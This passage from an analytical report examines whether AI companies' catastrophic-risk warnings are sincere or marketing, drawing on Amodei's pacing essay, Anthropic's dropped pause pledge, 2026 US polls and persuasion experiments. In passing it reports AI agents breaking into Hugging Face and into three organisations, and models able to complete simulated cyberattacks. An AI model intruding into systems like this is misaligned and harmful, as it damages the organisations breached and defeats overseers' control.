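Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He acknowledged that Anthropic's warnings had brought accusations of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually reaching an agreement with authoritarian governments. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and that Musk expected companies to withhold new abilities from the public without slowing their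 research.

The timing of Amodei's essay was risky for Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* explained that the banks handling Anthropic's share sale might postpone it or lower the price. Altman said the same day that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Amodei could foresee at least some of this, which makes his essay a more costly signal than a warning whose cost only becomes clear later. The sale went ahead in November and set a record, so the cost turned out to be small.

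A slowdown that bound everyone would also have suited Anthropic, because it would hurt the leading companies less than those trying to catch up. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI already dominated the most advanced work. Chinese state media saw the idea as an attempt to keep China out through "regulatory monopolies".

The measures Anthropic took alone are therefore better evidence than its call for others to join in. On November 30, after the share sale, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is about half of it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)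 reports that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse, while Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

That hold began only after Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) dates to earlier in November. The company also described its new measures as experiments, which it can end at any time.

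Spending on safety would be a useful measure of sincerity, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to publish a total. Amodei says only that Anthropic has always given safety "a substantial fraction" of its efforts. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that in recent months the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Taking skilled people off the next product is expensive, but part of their new work is to stop thieves from copying Anthropic's models, which any company with valuable property would pay for.

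### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety framework the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. AFP describes the new version as having two columns, one for steps Anthropic will take by itself and one for steps it won't commit to alone but thinks the whole industry should take.

Anthropic may have believed in the danger just as strongly after the change. A company that expects its rivals to continue might think that pausing alone would only give them the lead. The change does show how Anthropic acts when safety conflicts with competition, and it makes later warnings less informative. While the pledge stood, calling a model dangerous could oblige Anthropic to stop work. Since February, such a warning has committed it to less, so a company could more easily issue one without believing it.

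By June both Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing new models every four to six weeks. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites a report that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of which it could not cancel. The company disclosed a higher total in November. A company has to pay bills of that size from sales, so its managers have a strong reason not to pause for long, whatever they believe. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

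He also says that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. That fits a company whose leaders believe the danger is real and also want to beat their competitors.

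### The suspicion that companies say too little

Other critics think the companies understate the danger to protect their sales. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. The AI forecaster Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects that Amodei seems to think good choices at home can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing them that far would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

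If this suspicion is right, companies should be most reassuring about products they want to sell. There is some evidence that they are. When outside scientists warned about chatbots and pathogens, the companies replied that their public models did not enable real harm. Anthropic made its most serious biological threshold harder to reach shortly before it released Mythos 5. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and omitted the comparison with human experts, whom it had outperformed.

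The two suspicions are compatible, because a company could exaggerate some dangers and understate others. Alarming talk about future AI may attract investors without delaying any product, while an alarming finding about a current model can delay its release. A self-interested company would therefore sound alarming about the models of 2030 and reassuring about the one it launches next week. Much of what Amodei and Hubinger have said fits this pattern, but they would also say it if the danger did lie mainly in the future.

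The main warnings about catastrophic misuse concern models that existed when the companies issued them. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was too good at breaking into software for general release, and OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber rating two days before the model went on sale. Both warnings restricted what the companies could sell. A company that warned only about the future to impress investors would not have issued them.

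### How far a motive discredits a warning

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model seriously helps attackers, and is convinced that the company would issue a warning whether or not the model did. The warning is then worthless as evidence, so the reader's estimate should stay at 20%. Many people who uncover a selfish motive wrongly conclude that the danger is imaginary.

A warning would be evidence of safety only if the company were more likely to warn about a harmless model than a dangerous one, as it would be if it invented dangers and hid real ones. The cyber warnings of 2026 are evidence against that pattern, because the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview and Astra could complete simulated attacks that earlier models could not.

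Where outsiders have made such checks, the company's motive hardly matters. A maintainer who fixes a flaw in OpenBSD does not need to know whether Anthropic reported it out of duty or for publicity. Motive matters most where readers have only the company's word, as with most of the biological tests and the details of the 2025 espionage campaign.

The same standard applies to the critics, several of whom have interests of their own. Altman was talking about a competitor's product, LeCun worked for a company that gave its models away, and Huang sells chips that Amodei wants to keep out of China. Their interests are a reason to check their claims about Anthropic, but they do not make those claims false. Serazio, who has no product to sell, sees no conflict between the two readings and writes that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising".

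## How the public reads the warnings: polls and experiments

In a September 2026 poll on whether people in the AI industry believe their own warnings, about 26% of Americans answered that the warnings were marketing. In another poll later that month, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If both polls are right, at least 48% of Americans distrust these leaders without believing that the warnings are marketing.

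### The question about motive

The research firm Public First ran the first of these polls for Politico. It surveyed 2,064 US adults online from September 13 to 15, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes the 26% as people who thought AI leaders' warnings of existential risk were a marketing stunt.

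Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian article on Politico's wider poll of six countries, paraphrases the question differently. It says people chose whether staff at AI laboratories truly feared that "AI will kill us all" or were making a "marketing move" to promote their products. People may be more willing to believe a worried engineer than a chief executive with shares to sell, so if Digi24 is right, the poll is weaker evidence about how Americans see company leaders than Landymore suggests.

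The other 74% did not all think the warnings were sincere. On another question in the same poll, about pausing AI development, 22% did not know what they thought, and a similar share may have had no view on motive. Still, people in all six countries (the US, Canada, the UK, France, Spain and Germany) leaned towards thinking the warnings sincere.

Public First also asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity. In the US, 17% thought this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish article, gives the remaining answers as 15% for a very small risk and 7% for none. Most headlines used the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk, but only 37% saw a significant risk or thought the outcome almost certain.

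These questions are about extinction, not catastrophic misuse. Someone who expects criminals to shut down hospitals with AI, but expects humanity to survive, could truthfully answer that the risk is very small. The poll therefore measures whether people think the industry is sincere about its most extreme warning. They could view a system card's claims about hacking or viruses quite differently.

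### More people fear misuse than rogue AI

The second poll, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves.

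CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order in a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to do harm. This agreement is useful because the order held even though the news that month was mostly about loss of control. In the previous weeks, researchers had warned about extinction and OpenAI had explained how its agents broke into Hugging Face.

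"Harm to humanity" is a broad phrase. A person who chose misuse in the Quinnipiac poll may have been thinking of a biological weapon, or of government surveillance, war or fraud.

One earlier poll, conducted by the Bullfinch Group in September 2025, did mention weapons. It covered 2,000 adults, who were asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, with the development of biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons and the blackmailing of users as examples. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The question is a poor measure of belief in catastrophic misuse because it is only about what "could" happen, and anyone who expects a single case of AI-assisted blackmail should answer yes. Demand Progress also campaigns on the subject, and its question suggests the dangers to respondents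 before they answer.

### How people can believe the danger and distrust the speaker

In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much" and 3% had a lot. Since 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust, at least 47% of Americans must hold both views.

One reason may be that their fear did not come from the companies, so they could ignore every statement by Altman or Amodei and still be afraid. In an Associated Press interview about AI, Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, talked about the film "Terminator" and said that people relate to it. Others may have heard about the Hugging Face break-in or listened to university scientists.

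Distrust can also increase fear, because people who think a company is careless have more reason to worry about what it is building. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended September 20 found that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). These people may hear a company's warning about its own model as an admission, and believe it for the same reason they would believe a factory owner who admitted to a leak.

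Trust also covers more than honesty. Respondents who have no trust in a chief executive may think he lies, or that he tells the truth but will put profit first anyway. Quinnipiac's question does not separate the two, but a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,064 adults from May 13 to 15 gives some idea. It asked whether AI companies were encouraging the use of AI for each of four reasons. CBS News (2026) reports that 78% said yes to "give themselves more power" and 71% to making scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% said yes to both. Many Americans therefore seem to think the companies have both selfish and worthy aims.

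The party differences also suggest that the people most suspicious of the companies are not the ones who most often dismiss their warnings. In the CBS News poll, 83% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans thought the companies wanted more power, but Digi24 reports that Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to call the warnings marketing. The comparison is rough because one poll grouped people by party and the other by vote. President Trump called the warnings a hoax around the time of the September poll, and his voters may have been following him more than judging the companies.

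Low trust extends to researchers. In a study described in ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*, Americans gave AI scientists an average trustworthiness score of 2.97, compared with 3.62 for climate scientists and just under 3.6 for scientists in general. AI scientists also scored lower than climate scientists on sharing the public's values, at 2.67 compared with 3.31. A researcher who warns about an AI model therefore starts with less public trust than one who warns about the climate.

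### Trust in whom?

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that perceived risk and trust both predicted whether people wanted to slow AI down. People who trusted the government to regulate AI supported regulation more, while those who trusted industry supported it less. These correlations do not show that losing trust in a company makes people want regulation.

They do fit the 2026 polls. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major part in setting standards. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (October 8, 2026), about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI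 under human control.

If AI companies issue warnings to become the public's trusted protectors, as some critics suspect, the warnings have not worked. Americans seem to accept that there is a danger and to want someone other than the companies to deal with it. Those views are consistent with the other suspicion, that the companies want regulation, though few respondents can have been thinking of rules that Anthropic or OpenAI drafted.

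People can support outside control without trusting the government to provide it. The AP-NORC poll found that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and that few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. In May, 67% told CBS News that government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that AI is used appropriately.

### Why September 2026 was an unusual month

Public First began its poll five days after Jacob Coxon's resignation and one day after Amodei's call for a slowdown. On the last day of polling, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser from the opposite end of politics, headlined a Washington forum on controlling AI (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*). In the Reuters/Ipsos poll the following weekend, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

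This probably affected the question about motive more than the others. Coxon had just given up a large sum to say that his colleagues were sincere, so people who had heard about him had an unusually good reason to reject the marketing explanation. No earlier poll is known to have included the same question, so it is unclear whether 26% was low or typical for the year. A poll taken in April, when Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview and selling access to selected partners, might have found more suspicion.

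Broader attitudes changed much less. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. That rise could be chance if the August sample was about the same size as September's.

Comparing different pollsters is riskier, because small changes in wording produce large differences:

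| Poll in 2026 | What it asked about | More harm | More good | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | People's day-to-day lives | 53% | 34% | 13% had no opinion |
| Bentley-Gallup | AI's overall effect | 39% | 9% | 52% said equal harm and good |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Effect on society | 39% | 11% | 50% were unsure or did not answer |

The Bentley University and Gallup figures come from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Quinnipiac reported that a majority chose harm. Gallup also reported an answer for people who saw equal amounts of harm and good, and more than half chose it. Accurate headlines about the two polls could therefore leave readers with opposite impressions of how worried Americans are.

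### How deep the fear goes

It is easy for a respondent to say that AI may end humanity, so the answer may be a poor guide to how much people worry. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all respondents, did not name AI.

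Jain's headline goes too far, since a voter can care about AI and still name prices and health care first. But people who truly expected to die from AI would normally rank it near the top. Many respondents who voiced that fear were probably expressing general unease, or had in mind something so distant that they saw no point in voting on it. The September results call for the same caution, because the 17% of Americans who answered "almost certain" have not necessarily changed their plans.

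Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American policy group, told Politico that the six-country poll showed a classic technology panic, in which people have heard frightening stories about the future but few have felt the benefits. In every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI. Chilson expects people to become less afraid as they gain experience with it.

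Gallup's results suggest that familiarity with AI has not so far made people calmer about it. The share of Americans who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, while the share who think it does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% between 2025 and 2026. Both shares rose in every age group. Among adults under 30, 47% now see more harm than good, and the share with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year. Much of this negative opinion may be about jobs rather than weapons or hacking.

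### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Polls can show what people think but not whether a warning made them think it. To find that out, researchers have to give the warning to some people at random and withhold it from others.

The best experiment of this kind tests the charge that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the US and UK, and registered their plans in advance. They showed each participant one of several sets of news headlines. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some described immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and some described benefits. Participants then said how concerned they were about different dangers.

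People who read the headlines warning of catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. In every group, people remained much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction. With an average of 3,600 people in each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi would probably have detected any drop in concern about immediate harms unless it was small.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at the wrong thing. It is less useful against the version that critics such as Kayser-Bril apply to legislators. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiment does not settle how warnings affect research funding, the choice of experts or regulators' attention.

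Reading a few headlines once is also a poor substitute for following real news. People who read warnings of catastrophe every week for years might react differently, losing interest in smaller harms or no longer believing the warnings. The experiment tested warnings about AI in general, not a company's statements about its own model.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

No published experiment appears to have given people the same warning about AI misuse while varying only the speaker. Such an experiment would directly show how much a company's name makes its warning more or less convincing. The available studies address this question indirectly and in different ways.

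*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured the effect of a speaker who has no AI product to sell. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard in March 2026. It was followed by about 35 minutes of conversation with Greg Kestin, a physicist who raised counterarguments, and questions from the audience. The 89 people surveyed put the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at an average of 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it.

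| How much people already knew | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

Newcomers changed their answers most and also became more confident in them. If this holds more widely, warnings most influence the people least able to check them. The study is weak evidence for this, however, because it had no comparison group, the speaker was one of its two authors, and participants answered the second survey just after listening to him, when some may have felt pressure to agree. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and their average answer beforehand was about 50%, compared with 16% among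 AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne) tested warnings from different sources, using labels on false information on social media. In an experiment with 2,049 people, the labels came from the platform, other users, an AI system or fact-checkers. All four reduced trust in the false information, and the AI's labels worked slightly better than the rest. The platform is the nearest parallel to an AI company, because it was warning people about something on its own service. Its labels worked even though many people distrust social media companies. But the platform was warning about someone else's post, while an AI developer is warning about its own model, which it continues to sell.

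### Admitting a fault

Psychologists use the term "stealing thunder" for revealing damaging facts about oneself before an opponent does. The usual example is a defence lawyer who tells the jury about a client's criminal record before the prosecutor can. The admission makes the speaker seem honest and the fact less shocking. On this account, a company that reports its model's dangers first should keep more trust than one whose critics find them.

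An experiment on a related question partly supports this. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) tested how 1,500 people reacted to public health messages written with AI. When the institution disclosed the use of AI at the start, people found the message less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but their view of the institution held up. When they learned of it afterwards, they trusted the source much less and thought it less transparent.

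AI companies face a similar choice after an accident. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations, and the experiment suggests that staying silent and being found out would have harmed it more. The result applies less well to warnings about what a model might do, because a company can be proud of a model that finds flaws in every major operating system, whereas few people take pride in having a machine write their health advice. Readers may take such a warning as a boast and give the company no credit for candour.

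An admission can also have no effect. In a study of 508 people, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed some participants a disclaimer that a chatbot's training data was uncertain before the chatbot told them about nanoparticles in sunscreen. The disclaimer did not significantly change their trust in the chatbot or its information. Their prior beliefs mattered more. Many readers of a system card may likewise interpret it according to what they already believe about the company.

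A two-sided message mentions a weakness as well as the strengths. Research on persuasion suggests that such a message works best when the speaker also answers the weakness, and that merely mentioning it helps little. System cards follow this pattern by describing a danger and then the safeguards meant to contain it. A cynical company could therefore use a warning to make its reassurance more convincing, but a sincere one would use the same order, because readers need to know the danger before they can judge the safeguards.

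### Warnings that attract

Warning labels sometimes make a product more appealing, which researchers call the forbidden-fruit effect. A notice about violence, for example, can draw viewers to a film. A warning about a powerful AI model might likewise bring the company customers but also attract criminals who would harm the public.

There is little direct evidence of how attackers or customers respond to warnings about AI. The evidence on attackers is limited to online discussion of misusing GPT-2 in 2019, which led to no misuse that OpenAI could find. On customers, there are only the opinions of executives, and those at OpenAI disagree about whether fear attracts business.

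The film example applies poorly to most buyers of AI. A viewer can satisfy curiosity about a violent film in two hours at little risk, but a bank choosing software for its staff has to consider regulators and its own security. It is more plausible that a warning would attract a curious teenager, or a hacker who learns from it that a model is worth jailbreaking. Nobody has published an experiment on either group.

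### Headlines and the documents behind them

Probably few people have read a 124-page system card, but no study appears to have counted them or asked ordinary readers what they think "cannot rule out" means. Most people probably see the warnings only in the news, and the Reuters/Ipsos figure of 69% who had followed the slowdown story measures attention to the news.

*The guarded engagement loop* describes a theory in which news organisations act as "amplification stations" that pass on, interpret and magnify signals of risk. It also cites a large study of AI headlines worldwide. Most of those headlines were neutral, so the press as a whole is less alarmist about AI than its most famous headlines. Among the rest, negative headlines outnumbered positive ones, and in richer countries about 24% of all headlines were negative.

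When journalists distort these warnings, they mostly do so by leaving out the conditions attached to them, as many did with GPT-2 and ChatGPT agent. A count of negative words would miss this. Coverage of the polls also drops qualifications. Landymore's headline describes a majority of Americans as "terrified", but the total behind it includes everyone who saw a moderate risk. The Blaze writes that 31% wanted development to continue "unabated", while Digi24 describes the same answer as continuing development to gain significant benefits.

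Someone who knows a precautionary classification only from the claim that "AI can help amateurs make bioweapons" will reasonably expect to see such weapons, and after a few years without them will conclude that the company lied or was wrong. The company will correctly reply that it never said so, but that person will no longer pay attention to the next warning. Companies share responsibility for the misunderstanding because they choose the wording of their announcements and know how newspapers report them.

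Researchers could test most of this cheaply with Hoes and Gilardi's method. They could show participants a cyber warning attributed to OpenAI, a university or the UK's AI Security Institute, with "cannot rule out" in half the versions and "can" in the rest. They would then need to ask participants separately whether the speaker believes the warning and whether it is true. None of the 2026 polls separated these questions when asking about misuse.
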